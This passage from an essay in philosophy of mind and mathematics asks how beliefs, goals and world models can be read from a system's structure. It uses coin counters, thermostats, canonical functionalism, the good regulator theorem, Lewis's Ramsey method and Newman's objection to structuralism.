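v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

for every internal state z. Here dyn is the step by which the internal state changes, and dyn_phys is the true physics. A model that got the physics wrong would fail this test, so the equation is no use as a general account of belief, which has to leave room for error.

The engineers' equation, on its own, also has trivial solutions. If the physical system is a pendulum, v can translate every internal state as "hanging at rest". A pendulum at rest stays at rest, so the two sides always agree, even though v ignores the internal state. The consistency equation has similar solutions, which assign the same belief to every state and assume that inputs carry no information. Every machine has a trivial interpretation like this, so finding a solution is informative only if the solution isn't trivial.

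### A device that counts coin tosses

A device could store a single number, n, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 whenever a coin lands heads, and goes down by 1 whenever it lands tails. So n is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Virgo and colleagues interpret a device of this kind as judging between the hypothesis that the coin lands heads with chance p and the hypothesis that it lands heads with chance 1 − p. If p is more than a half, the first hypothesis is a bias towards heads and the second is an equally strong bias towards tails.

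It is easiest to work with odds. Let odds(n) be the probability of a heads bias in state n divided by the probability of a tails bias. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the first of these probabilities by p and the second by 1 − p. It also divides both by the same total, which cancels out. Meanwhile, the device moves from n to n + 1, so the consistency equation becomes

odds(n + 1) = r × odds(n), where r = p/(1 − p).

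Tails adds no further condition, because it takes the device from n + 1 back to n and divides the odds by r. This is the same equation as the one for f, with r in place of 2, and its solutions are

odds(n) = c × rⁿ

for any positive c and r. The constant c is the odds before the first toss. If r is 1, both hypotheses describe a fair coin and the interpretation is trivial. If r is less than 1, the two hypotheses have simply swapped names.

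If the starting odds are even, c is 1. If p is 0.8, then r is 4, and the odds at n = 2 are 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94%. If p is 0.6, then r is 1.5, and the odds at n = 2 are 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%. The last column of this table shows the results if the device instead starts with a probability near 1 that the coin is biased towards tails.

| n | p = 0.8, even odds at the start | p = 0.6, even odds at the start | p = 0.8, odds of 1 to 16 at the start |
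|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 77% | 80% |

All three columns describe the same device, down to the last atom. In state 2, it is nearly certain of a heads bias, or mildly inclined to believe in one, or undecided. (Virgo and colleagues chose p = 0.75, for which the odds should be 3ⁿ. The formula in their appendix contains a slip, since its two probabilities add up to a half.)

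The example also shows how a consistent belief can be false. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails differ by ten or more over a third of the time. If heads are ten ahead and p is 0.8, the device assigns odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, to a bias that the coin doesn't have. These odds are consistent with the device's model, which doesn't include fair coins.

The device's model can't include the hypothesis that the coin is fair alongside the two biased ones. One head followed by one tail returns the device to its earlier state, so it has to end up with the same belief. But the chance of a head and then a tail is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for either biased coin and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a fair one. Bayes' rule would therefore make the fair coin more probable after the two tosses, and the equation fails. The only biases that can appear together in the model are p and 1 − p, because only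 they have the same value of p × (1 − p). This limit on how the device can divide up the world follows from the transitions alone.

A device that stores the number of heads and the number of tails separately can be interpreted in more ways. Virgo and colleagues show that one can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it starts by treating every bias as equally likely and then sees three heads and one tail, it estimates the chance of heads as two thirds. One can also subtract one count from the other and reuse the interpretation with two hypotheses, under which the same state means 94% confidence that the coin is the heads-biased kind. So a single device can have two consistent interpretations that differ in ontology and not just in degree of confidence, since one includes a continuous range of possible coins and the other includes only two kinds.

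The equation also doesn't determine whether the hypotheses are about a coin, because it only uses the probability that each hypothesis assigns to each input. If "the coin is bent" and "the person tossing it is cheating" give heads the same probability, replacing one hypothesis with the other doesn't affect consistency.

### What all the solutions share

The columns of the table have something in common, which is easier to see with logarithms. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

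log odds(n) = log c + n × log r.

Every head therefore raises the log-odds by the same amount, log r. The solutions differ in the starting log-odds and the size of each step, but in all of them the change from n = 3 to n = 5 is twice the change from n = 2 to n = 3.

Temperature scales are related in the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but on both scales, warming from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice as large a change as warming from 10 °C to 20 °C (36 and 18 degrees in Fahrenheit). Economists treat utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to someone, in much the same way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying four axioms determine a utility function u only up to replacing u with au + b, where a is positive (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). So one can compare differences in a person's utilities, but the zero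 and the unit are conventions.

A system's beliefs may be objective even though the equations have more than one solution. With temperature, only the features that all adequate scales share are facts, and the rest comes from the scale. The philosopher Robert Matthews developed a measurement account of belief in *The Measure of Mind* (2007), in which sentences describe people's beliefs much as numbers describe temperatures. On this approach, the counter has an objective state of belief, consisting of whatever the columns of the table have in common.

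I think the comparison is right about the mathematics, but changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit is only a relabelling, whereas confidences of 94% and 69% are different claims. The zero of the log-odds scale isn't a convention either, because it marks where the two hypotheses are equally likely. One can also check the columns against actual coins. If a factory makes equal numbers of coins with chances of heads of 0.8 and 0.2, a reading of 94% in state 2 is exactly right, while 69% is much too cautious.

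If we keep only what the solutions share, we can no longer say how confident the device is, or even which hypothesis it favours. We can say only that each head counts equally in favour of a heads bias. This is little more than a description of a counter, which we already had before interpreting the device. McCarthy's rule of crediting a system only with the beliefs that every reasonably good map assigns would have the same result here.

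The features common to all solutions also depend on which solutions we admit. If we admit the trivial solution, it is no longer true in every solution that heads are evidence of something. If we admit a model with other hypotheses, the evidence is about different things in different solutions. Physicists had good reasons to restrict temperature scales in advance, and they found reasons to restrict them further when thermodynamics gave temperature a natural zero. Perhaps some further fact about the device could similarly restrict which beliefs we can attribute to it, and the most obvious place to look is its behavior.

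### Beliefs and stakes

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extended the consistency equation to machines that act. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard mathematical description of a decision problem. It specifies a hidden state of the world, the available actions, how these actions affect the hidden state and the inputs, and a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. Solving it means finding the actions that maximize expected reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

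Their interpretation therefore assigns a goal to the machine as well as beliefs. It has to meet two conditions. The beliefs must update consistently, as before, and the machine's output in each state must be the best action given the belief assigned to that state. If ω(m) is the output in state m, and π* is the rule that gives the best action for each belief, the second condition is

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

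To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo used a decision problem from Edward Sondik's work that has a known solution. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. Its output changes from one action to the other when the number reaches 0.1188.

The rewards don't have to exist physically, and the machine never observes them. Biehl and Virgo also allow an interpretation on which a machine without any outputs believes it is influencing the world. If someone cut the wire from a thermostat to the boiler, the thermostat could still be consistently interpreted this way.

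Suppose the coin counter now bets on a heads bias whenever n is 2 or more and never otherwise. A bet is worth making if the odds are greater than the loss divided by the win. With p = 0.8 and an even start, the odds are 4 at n = 1 and 16 at n = 2, so this betting is optimal if the possible loss is, say, ten times the possible win. With p = 0.6, the odds are 1.5 and 2.25, and the same betting is optimal if the possible loss is twice the possible win. With the values in the third column of the table, the odds are 1/4 and 1, and the betting is optimal if the possible win is twice the possible loss.

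So we can describe the device as confident but facing a large loss, as less confident with less to lose, or as undecided but attracted by a good prize. For any c, and any r above 1, some stakes fit, because there is always a number between c × r and c × r². The betting therefore determines which stakes go with which beliefs, but it doesn't rule out any of the non-trivial solutions. This freedom doesn't come from redundant states in the description of the device, since no two of its states are interchangeable once it bets.

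Knowing the stakes would help. If the device stands to lose exactly five times as much as it can win, and it starts with even odds, then r must lie between √5 and 5. This puts p between about 0.69 and 0.83 and excludes 0.6. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalizes this method. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two medical treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. An experimenter gradually changes the probability of this factor, tells the agent about the change, and notes when the agent switches treatments. If the experimenter knows how much the agent values each outcome, they can infer from the switching point how well the agent thinks the treatments work. Repeating this procedure can recover a causal model of the part of the world that matters to the agent's goal.

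The relevant stakes are how good or bad the outcomes are for the device, and these don't have to be proportional to the money. A more elaborate counter might accept bets with losses of up to 4 times the win at n = 1, 16 times at n = 2, and 64 times at n = 3. These limits seem to imply odds of 4ⁿ, and so p = 0.8. But if those losses are only 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as bad as the win is good, the odds are 1.5ⁿ and p is 0.6. A change in how the device values money can exactly offset a change in r for every bet it accepts.

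Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets an interpreter measure the device's utilities separately, but only by assuming some of its beliefs. The interpreter offers the device a choice of lotteries and works out how much it values each prize, assuming that it believes the stated chances. The interpreter can then use these utilities to find the device's other beliefs, but still needs a way to establish the first one. Levine notes that without further assumptions it is impossible, even in principle, to recover an agent's model and its goal together from behaviour alone.

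Human interpreters make such assumptions all the time. We expect other people to dislike pain and to believe what they see, and we infer the rest. In practice, this leaves far fewer interpretations to choose from. But these assumptions come from our knowledge of people, and neither of Biehl and Virgo's conditions supplies them for an unfamiliar device.

### What the equation rules out

The consistency equation has many solutions, but it still constrains interpretations. Virgo and colleagues proved that a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. To see why, suppose that any input could take the machine from any state to any other. Given a state y and an input s that the interpretation considers possible in y, Bayes' rule gives a single new belief, which depends only on y and s. The machine might end up in any of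 its states, so they must all be assigned this same belief, which makes the interpretation trivial.

The argument applies no matter how unlikely some of the transitions are. For example, heat can flip the bits in a computer's memory. If it could in principle flip any combination of them in one step, every transition would be possible, and the computer would have no non-trivial beliefs, even if it ran for years without an error.

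A similar problem affects the coin counter, because nobody can build one that counts without limit. If it stays at 1,000 when another head arrives, consistency requires odds(1,000) = r × odds(1,000), which is impossible for finite, positive odds unless r is 1. Making the device completely certain of a heads bias at 1,000 doesn't help, because a heads-biased coin can still land tails, which would leave the device just as certain at 999, and so on all the way down. So the interpretation of the unlimited counter doesn't carry over exactly to any counter that can be built, although it would work perfectly until the count reached 1,000.

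The obvious remedy is to require updating to be only approximately correct. Virgo and colleagues expected that consistency equations for approximate reasoning would exist, but left them for future work. Such an equation would admit more maps than the exact one, and someone would have to decide how large an error to allow.

The equation is too lenient when the machine receives an input that the interpretation gave a probability of zero. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so Virgo and colleagues let the machine move to any belief. They compare this to the way that anything follows from a contradiction in logic.

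This leniency makes it possible to interpret any machine whose next state is determined by its present state and input. For example, McCarthy's thermostat goes to state 1 after a low input, whatever state it was in. Suppose that the outside world has four conditions, numbered like the thermostat's four states, and that the thermostat is always certain that the world is in the condition with the same number as its own state. Suppose it is also always certain that the next input will be low and that the world will then go to condition 1. If the next input is low, the thermostat goes to state 1, as this belief requires. If the next input is high, the equation doesn't restrict what the thermostat believes next, because it had considered a high input impossible. The interpretation is consistent, and it is nontrivial in the technical sense because different states have different beliefs, but it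 describes a thermostat that is certain about everything and learns nothing from being wrong.

This resembles Putnam's rock, since in both cases the map has to be correct for only some of the transitions. Virgo and colleagues mention several ways to tighten the definition, such as admitting only interpretations that give every input some chance of occurring. This restriction allows the interpretations of the unlimited coin counter but excludes the one I just described.

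### Controllers that contain models

The equations so far leave out how well a system performs its task. Control engineers have long thought that success at a task can itself show that a system contains a model. According to the internal model principle, a controller that can reliably counteract a certain class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them.

A telescope with a motor illustrates the idea. The Earth's rotation makes a star drift out of view, and the motor has to turn the telescope to compensate. Suppose that the motor corrects its position until the star is in the centre, and from then on simply turns at a constant rate. Each position of the motor now corresponds to a position of the Earth. If μ is the function that gives the motor's position for each position of the Earth, then

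μ(next position of the Earth) = next position of the motor, starting from μ(present position of the Earth).

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl et al., 2025) defines a model by an equation of this form. It also requires every state of the model to correspond to some state of the thing it models, which excludes the trick with the motionless pendulum. Its function goes from the world to the controller, whereas an interpretation map goes from the system to beliefs about the world. Letting each state of the controller stand for all the states of the world that correspond to it reverses the direction. The paper proves that every model of this kind gives rise to a consistent interpretation in this way. The interpretation is rather limited, because the controller never learns anything from its inputs. The motor's belief about the Earth changes as the motor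 turns, but it would change in the same way if clouds covered the sky.

Baltieri and colleagues also criticize the assumptions behind the principle. One is that the controller stops responding to its inputs once it has reached its target, as the motor does. This isn't true of a controller that must keep correcting for random disturbances. Another is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they found hard to justify. Without this assumption, they could prove only that the controller models the whole system, including itself, not that it models the environment in particular.

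### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a more sweeping claim in their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, published in 2025, points out that their proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. It replaces their result with a theorem about every regulator, using a different notion of a model. The new theorem shows that one can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

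These beliefs are simpler than probabilities because each only lists the states that the environment might be in. Updating a belief means working out what each state on the list would turn into and crossing out the results that don't fit the new input. The new list may be longer than necessary, which counts as forgetting, but it must not leave out a state that the evidence allows.

A simplified thermostat shows how the theorem works. The room warms by one degree a minute when the thermostat is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches on at 19 degrees or below, switches off at 21 or above, and stays as it is at 20. Its goal is to keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees. If it is on at 19, the room warms to 20 and then 21, where the thermostat switches off. The room then cools to 20 and then 19, where the thermostat switches on again. The system therefore cycles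 through four combinations of thermostat state and room temperature: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. A set of combinations is called closed if the system never leaves it once inside. In the paper, a system is a good regulator if it has at least one closed set in which the goal is always met.

We find the thermostat's beliefs by looking up which temperatures go with each of its states in the closed set. It believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

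These beliefs update correctly. If the thermostat is on, a reasoner with its belief would expect the room to be at 20 or 21 degrees a minute later. If the next input is for 20 degrees, the reasoner can rule out 21. The thermostat stays on, and its belief, 19 or 20, includes the correct temperature.

The proof generalises this example. Suppose that y is on the list for the regulator's state x. Then the combination of x and y belongs to the closed set, and so does the combination that follows it, x′ and y′. Hence y′ is on the list for x′. The new list therefore includes every state compatible with the evidence, which is all that consistency requires. Since the goal is met throughout the closed set, the regulator always believes that its goal is met. The argument works in reverse too, so every consistent set of beliefs about the environment corresponds to a closed set.

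A consistent interpretation need not be unique. The thermostat has a larger closed set that also meets its goal, in which the room can be anywhere from 18 to 21 degrees when the thermostat is on and from 19 to 22 when it is off. This set gives the thermostat vaguer but equally consistent beliefs. The interpretation also need not use the thermostat's actual environment. If the thermostat could regulate the level of water in a tank, as Dennett imagined, the theorem also gives an interpretation in which its beliefs are about water, even while it hangs in a living room.

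The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which does its job of holding a door open but has only one state. Its single belief is therefore a list of all the situations in the closed set, and it never changes. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* counts this interpretation as trivial and advises against taking it too seriously. The paper contrasts the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. Under the theorem, the detective's beliefs would change with the evidence and reflect what the detective really knows. Most systems fall between these two, and the paper gives no measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

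According to the paper, the observer chooses the map, but the patterns in the system's behaviour that make a map possible are real. In the thermostat example, anyone can check that the four combinations lead only to one another, and no observer can change this. But the observer decided to treat the thermostat as the agent and the room as its environment, chose the range of 18 to 22 degrees as its goal, and picked one of the closed sets.

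The paper suggests three ways one might remove the observer. The first is to study every way of dividing the system into agent and environment, together with every goal and every way of achieving it. This would leave the observer nothing to choose, but it would list all the interpretations without determining which is correct. The second is to score the interpretations numerically and prefer those with the best scores, but then one would have to justify the choice of score. The third is to appeal to biology and treat staying alive as an organism's basic goal, so that the goal is met in exactly those states in which the organism still exists.

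The biological suggestion would help choose a goal for an animal, though less obviously for a thermostat. Once the goal is chosen, one could also settle on the largest closed set that meets it, since combining all such sets always gives another closed set that meets it. But the theorem starts from a list of the environment's possible states, which somebody has to write, and this list already determines the kinds of things in the thermostat's ontology. The thermostat's beliefs will be about the air if the list consists of air temperatures, or about the residents' discomfort if it consists of degrees of discomfort.

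## What a system's structure fixes and what it leaves open

Before we could find beliefs in the thermostat, someone had to list the conditions the room could be in. We can instead start from the system alone, ignore what its states are about, and ask only which of them would lead to different responses. Once someone has specified the inputs and outputs, this question has exactly one answer.

### Merging states with the same future

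When a lift is at the third floor with its doors open, its controller might store a waiting request from the seventh in either of two memory registers. If the lift would respond the same way to every sequence of button presses, alarms and delays whichever register is used, nobody could find out through its normal controls which one holds the request. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, treat these two conditions as a single state.

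Their definition uses the idea of a state's future. For any state x and any finite sequence of inputs w, let b(x, w) be the output that the system would show if it started in x and then received w. The sequence may be empty, in which case b(x, w) is the output in x itself. Two states x and y are equivalent if

b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every w.

We get the canonical structure by dropping states the system can never reach from its starting state and merging equivalent states.

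Kanai and Ma's example is a machine that receives 0s and 1s and shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It starts in state a.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

States a and b both show "even". After a 0, each leads to the other, so the output is still "even". After a 1, they lead to c and d, which both show "odd". From c and d, a 0 leads back to the same pair and a 1 leads to a and b. Whatever inputs arrive, a machine that started in a and one that started in b will always be in the same pair, and will therefore show the same output. So a and b are equivalent, and so are c and d. But a and c are not, because they already show different outputs before any input arrives. Merging leaves two states:

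| Merged state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (a and b) | E | O | even |
| O (c and d) | O | E | odd |

Two equivalent states x and y can be merged because any given input takes them to equivalent states, so the merged state has a definite successor for each input. If some sequence w could distinguish their successors after an input i, then i followed by w could distinguish x and y, which would contradict their equivalence.

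### Why there is only one such structure

Suppose two deterministic systems have the same inputs and outputs, and would respond identically to every sequence of inputs from their starting states. Kanai and Ma prove that the two systems have the same canonical structure, except perhaps for the names of the states.

The proof builds a machine from the behaviour itself. Let B(u) be the system's output after a sequence of inputs u. For each u, we list the output B(uv) for every further sequence v, where uv is u followed by v. These lists are the states of the new machine. If the machine is at the list for u and receives an input i, it moves to the list for ui.

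For the parity machine, 1, 100 and 111 have the same list because each sequence has an odd number of 1s. The sequences with an even number of 1s, such as 0, 11 and the empty sequence, all have a second list. So there are infinitely many sequences but only two lists.

In any physical system that behaves this way, the future of the state it reaches after u is the list for u. Two states therefore merge if and only if they have the same list, so each merged state corresponds to one list. Since the lists depend only on the behaviour, merging produces the same machine for every system with this behaviour. No machine with fewer states could behave this way, because one state can't have two different lists.

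Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Computer scientists have long used essentially the same construction, which goes back to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, to find the smallest automaton for a task. Their new proposal is that functionalists should state their theories of consciousness in terms of this structure. The proposal is partly a reply to Lerchner, because an observer who can label a voltage however they like still can't choose which states have the same future.

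The canonical structure also leaves out the memory that Chalmers used to make a trivial machine implement a prime tester. If a machine always outputs 0, all its states lead to the same future outputs, however much it records about its inputs. Its canonical structure therefore has only one state, which is too few to test for primes.

### Predictive states

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how much memory it takes to predict a process, uses a similar idea. It groups histories of a process that give the same probabilities for everything that could come next. These groups, called causal states, form the ε-machine. Kanai and Ma merge a given system's internal states rather than its observed histories, and they consider how the system would respond to every input.

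In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) extend these methods to processes that involve both chance and an agent's actions. They are interested in building simulated environments for testing AI agents. They use "world model" to mean any process that would produce the right relation between the agent's actions and its observations. It could be a simulation of the agent's surroundings or a record of the agent's own beliefs.

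When chance is involved, merging equivalent states doesn't always produce the smallest model. Suppose a box shows heads or tails whenever someone presses a button. On the first press it tosses a fair coin, and after that it repeats the first result. It has three states: not yet tossed, stuck on heads, and stuck on tails. Each state has a different future, so none of them merge. But a second box might contain either a coin with two heads or a coin with two tails, chosen at random in the factory. Two states are enough to describe this box, and pressing the button would never distinguish it from the first.

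Rosas and colleagues explain that a state can be redundant without being equivalent to any other state if its future is a mixture of the futures of several others. Here, the future of "not yet tossed" is an even mixture of the other two. They show that one can always remove this redundancy from a finite model by allowing some "probabilities" to be negative. But nobody can run such a model to generate a sequence of its states, and it is hard to say what those states would mean.

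The uniqueness result holds again for predictive models, whose states contain only information from the past. The two-state model of the box isn't predictive, because its state determines the first result before anyone has seen it. A predictive model of either box needs three states: nothing seen yet, heads seen, and tails seen. Rosas and colleagues prove that all predictive models of the same relation between actions and observations merge into one smallest model, which they call the ε-transducer. Perfect predictors must therefore end up distinguishing the same histories, even if they started with different models of the world.

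This is the strongest reason so far to think that a world model has an objective structure, but it doesn't settle the model's ontology. One predictor might believe that the box tosses a coin on the first press, and another that the factory put in a trick coin. They would make identical predictions, and their predictive states would merge into the same three.

Another example in the paper is a robot that handles a deck of 13 cards but sees only whether the top card is red or black. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. The cards can be arranged in 13!, or about 6 billion, ways, but arrangements with the same order of colours are equivalent for this robot. If six cards are red, there are only 1,716 colour orders. The robot needs to remember the order of the colours it has seen since the last shuffle, because the same cards come round again after 13 moves. The paper suggests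 that remembering the number of red and black cards is enough, which isn't quite right. The robot could predict perfectly without distinguishing the seven of hearts from the queen, or while taking the deck for a drum with 13 coloured panels.

### What counts as an output

Everything so far depends on which inputs and outputs we include. In McCarthy's thermostat, the heating is on only in states 1 and 2, and the strip is in the middle in states 2 and 3 and at opposite ends in 1 and 4. The thermostat has three canonical structures, depending on whether we count the heating, the strip's position, or both as outputs:

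| Output | States that merge | What the structure keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | Whether the last extreme input was low or high |
| Position of the strip | 2 with 3 | Whether the latest input was low, middling or high |
| Both | None | Both of these |

If only the heating counts as output, states 1 and 2 merge, because the heating is on in both and any given input takes both to the same next state. But McCarthy's interpretation gives these two states different beliefs, so it doesn't assign a single belief to the merged state. If only the strip's position counts as output, the three merged states correspond exactly to his three beliefs. So the canonical structure can rule out interpretations, but which ones it rules out depends on what counts as output.

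Kanai and Ma accept this. They write that a theory's substantive commitments lie in its choice of inputs, outputs, time scale and interventions, and that a theory of consciousness must specify which ones matter. Once these are specified, they determine which states merge.

This answers the objection that one can read any structure into any system. It doesn't settle which structure gives the thermostat's ontology, because the strip and the heating are both physical parts of it. We could treat the whole table as the objective fact, just as Shagrir's gate objectively computes both AND and OR. But then the thermostat has several sets of distinctions, and anyone asking how it divides up the world still has to pick one.

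Speech and movement surely count as a person's outputs, but it is less clear whether blushing, pupil size or blood pressure do. If we count everything a scientist could measure, including the activity of every neuron, almost no states will merge. The canonical structure will then be nearly as detailed as the physics, and will no longer separate the states that belong to a world model from the rest of the body.

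Kanai and Ma also acknowledge that no one can check a real system's response to every sequence of inputs. In practice, researchers would have to merge states whose futures are only approximately the same, which makes the result less unique. Suppose futures count as the same if their outputs never differ by more than one degree. A state that always shows 19 degrees then matches one that always shows 20, which matches one that always shows 21, but the first and last don't match. We could merge the 20 with either the 19 or the 21, and the definition doesn't determine which.

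### Different interiors with the same structure

If a machine always outputs 0, its canonical structure has only one state, because states merge when the differences between them never affect the output. This is a good result for a machine that only appears to test for primes. But it also holds for a machine that does test for primes, by working through divisors and remainders, and then outputs 0 regardless of the result, so the canonical structure leaves out a test that the machine really performs.

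Similarly, the parity machine keeps track of 0s as well as 1s. It is in a or c after an even number of 0s and in b or d after an odd number, so the difference between a and b is not the irrelevant detail it seemed to be. Merging the states removes the record of the 0s because the machine never displays it.

The problem is more serious for people. Someone completely paralysed but awake could still have a detailed model of the room, but their canonical structure would have a single state if only bodily movements counted as outputs. Kanai and Ma's general answer is that if internal events matter to consciousness, a theory should include them among the outputs or allow interventions on them. A brain scanner would then reveal many different states in the paralysed person. But this answer makes the result depend even more on the choice of outputs.

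Kanai and Ma discuss two other cases in which systems with different internal structures produce the same behaviour. The first involves recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into earlier parts. Some of these can be "unfolded" into a network that gives the same responses but only sends signals forwards. The second is a table that lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs. For the parity machine, a table covering every history of up to 20 inputs would have 2,097,151 entries. If the table covered histories of any length, and a device moved from entry to entry as inputs arrived, merging the equivalent entries would leave only E and O.

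Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends only on canonical structure, then a table with the same structure as a conscious brain is conscious too. They don't claim that a table could be conscious. Anyone who denies that such a table would be conscious has to name some further property that it lacks.

Kanai and Ma also deny that their view is behaviourism, because the canonical structure covers everything a system would do, not just what it actually does. But many behaviourists were also interested in what people are disposed to do. Kanai and Ma's theorem shows that a system's outward dispositions completely determine its canonical structure, so the structure can't add any information about the interior unless we count internal events as outputs.

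This matters for ontology because a world model may have separate parts for separate things. One warehouse robot might keep a separate record of each pallet's position and weight, while another might use a table of the kind just described. If the two robots would always behave the same way, they have the same canonical structure, but only the first has internal parts that correspond to individual pallets.

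The canonical structure also doesn't determine what the states are about. If the parity machine receives a 1 whenever a ferry crosses a river, E corresponds to the ferry being on the bank where it started. If the 1s come from a button that switches a lamp on and off, E corresponds to the lamp being as it was at the beginning. Kanai and Ma see the absence of such labels as an advantage because they want a basis for theories of consciousness that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. But when we ask whether a system has ferries or lamps in its ontology, we are asking for those labels.

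### Defining mental states by their roles

We can bring in some subject matter by describing how a state is related to things we already know about. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gave a general method for doing this, which he applied to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). The method starts with a theory that uses some new terms alongside words that we already understand. A very small theory of pain and worry might be:

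> Injury causes pain. Pain causes wincing and worry. Worry causes sleeplessness.

We replace the two mental terms with variables and claim only that something fills their places:

> There are an x and a y such that injury causes x, x causes wincing and y, and y causes sleeplessness.

This is called the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher F. P. Ramsey. The words "injury", "causes", "wincing" and "sleeplessness" keep their usual meanings. If exactly one pair of states makes the sentence true, then "pain" names the first and "worry" names the second. If neuroscientists discover that a certain pattern of nerve activity is the first member of the pair, it follows from the definition that this pattern is pain. They don't need an additional law to connect the mind to the brain.

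The unknowns here are the states that fill the roles, whereas in the consistency equation the unknown was a map from states to beliefs. But the question of uniqueness comes up again, and Lewis distinguished three cases:

- Exactly one set of things fills the roles. The terms name those things.
- Nothing fills the roles. The terms name nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning objects. (If something comes close enough to filling the roles, Lewis was willing to count it.)
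- Several sets of things fill the roles. Lewis thought that the terms then name nothing either, because we would have no good reason to pick one set over another.

The last case could easily arise for pain. Injury might set off two separate nerve pathways, each of which causes wincing and a further state that causes sleeplessness. By Lewis's rule, the word "pain" would then name nothing, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from finding a second pathway. A defender of the method would say the theory was too short, and that adding more of what we know about pain would leave only one candidate. Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope for this, but he also noted that a stronger theory is more likely to have nothing that fits it.

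Even when only one state fills a role, the role may not determine what the state is about. We might define a state in a frog's brain as the one that flies cause and that makes the tongue strike. Another definition might replace "flies" with "small dark moving things", and both could pick out the same state. The word "flies" comes from our vocabulary, and the success of the first definition doesn't show that the frog's model has a category for flies.

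Lewis's method also requires the old words to keep their meanings. The philosopher John Winnie had proved that no scientific theory can have only one realization, but his proof allowed a phrase like "is bigger than" to change its meaning when applied to unobserved things. Lewis replied that he had never allowed this, and that he wouldn't be surprised if someone who kept only the words for observable things ran into trouble. The mathematician Max Newman had already shown how severe this trouble could be.

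### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained structure using a group of people, some of whom know one another. If someone draws a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances, the dots and lines have the same structure as the people and their acquaintanceships, although a line on paper is nothing like knowing someone. In general, two systems have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that the relation in one system holds between members exactly when the relation in the other holds between their counterparts.

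Newman's objection was that if we know *only* structure, we know almost nothing. Suppose a closed drawer contains a spoon, a key and a coin, and someone who has never looked inside makes the following claim:

> There is some relation under which the things in the drawer form a chain of three. It holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third, and between no other pairs.

To make this true, we can take the relation that holds from the spoon to the key and from the key to the coin, and nowhere else. In Russell's logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation. Three things form nine ordered pairs, including the pairs of a thing with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair. There are therefore 2⁹, or 512, relations among the contents of the drawer, and they include every possible pattern. The claim would be true of any three things, so we can learn from it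 only that the drawer contains three things.

One might object that a mere list of pairs isn't a real relation. Newman answered that one can always find a real relation with the same pattern, at least once the objects have names. If we label the spoon 1, the key 2 and the coin 3, then "has a label one lower than" is a real relation, though not an interesting one. We could insist on an important relation, but Newman saw no way to judge the importance of relations when we know nothing about them except which things they connect. Importance would have to be a basic feature of the world, which he thought absurd. (Lewis later defended a similar idea under the name of naturalness.)

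Newman concluded that Russell must allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as one event happening next to another. The claim that events have a certain structure *under that relation* is then informative. But Newman warned that this concession makes Russell's theory much less appealing, because if we can know one thing about the external world besides its structure, someone may ask why we can't know others.

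Philosophers still disagree about how much Newman's objection proves. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other make a theory true, so our knowledge reduces to a claim about how many things there are, while on the second we know the actual pattern of relations but not which things stand in them, which is far from trivial. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell differently, arguing that Newman's charge of triviality doesn't show that claims about structure are uninformative.

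The canonical structure survives the objection because each of its transitions links a state to the one the system would physically go to after a given input. Listing pairs of a rock's states doesn't make it a parity machine, since the rock would still have to respond to 0s and 1s in the right way.

Newman's objection is much more damaging to the idea that a system's states are about whatever shares their structure. The two states of the parity machine match the two banks of a river, but they also match the Moon and a shoe if we may choose any relation between the Moon and the shoe. To exclude such matches, we have to specify which relations in the world count. We can't get this from the canonical structure, because it includes only relations between the system's own states, inputs and outputs.

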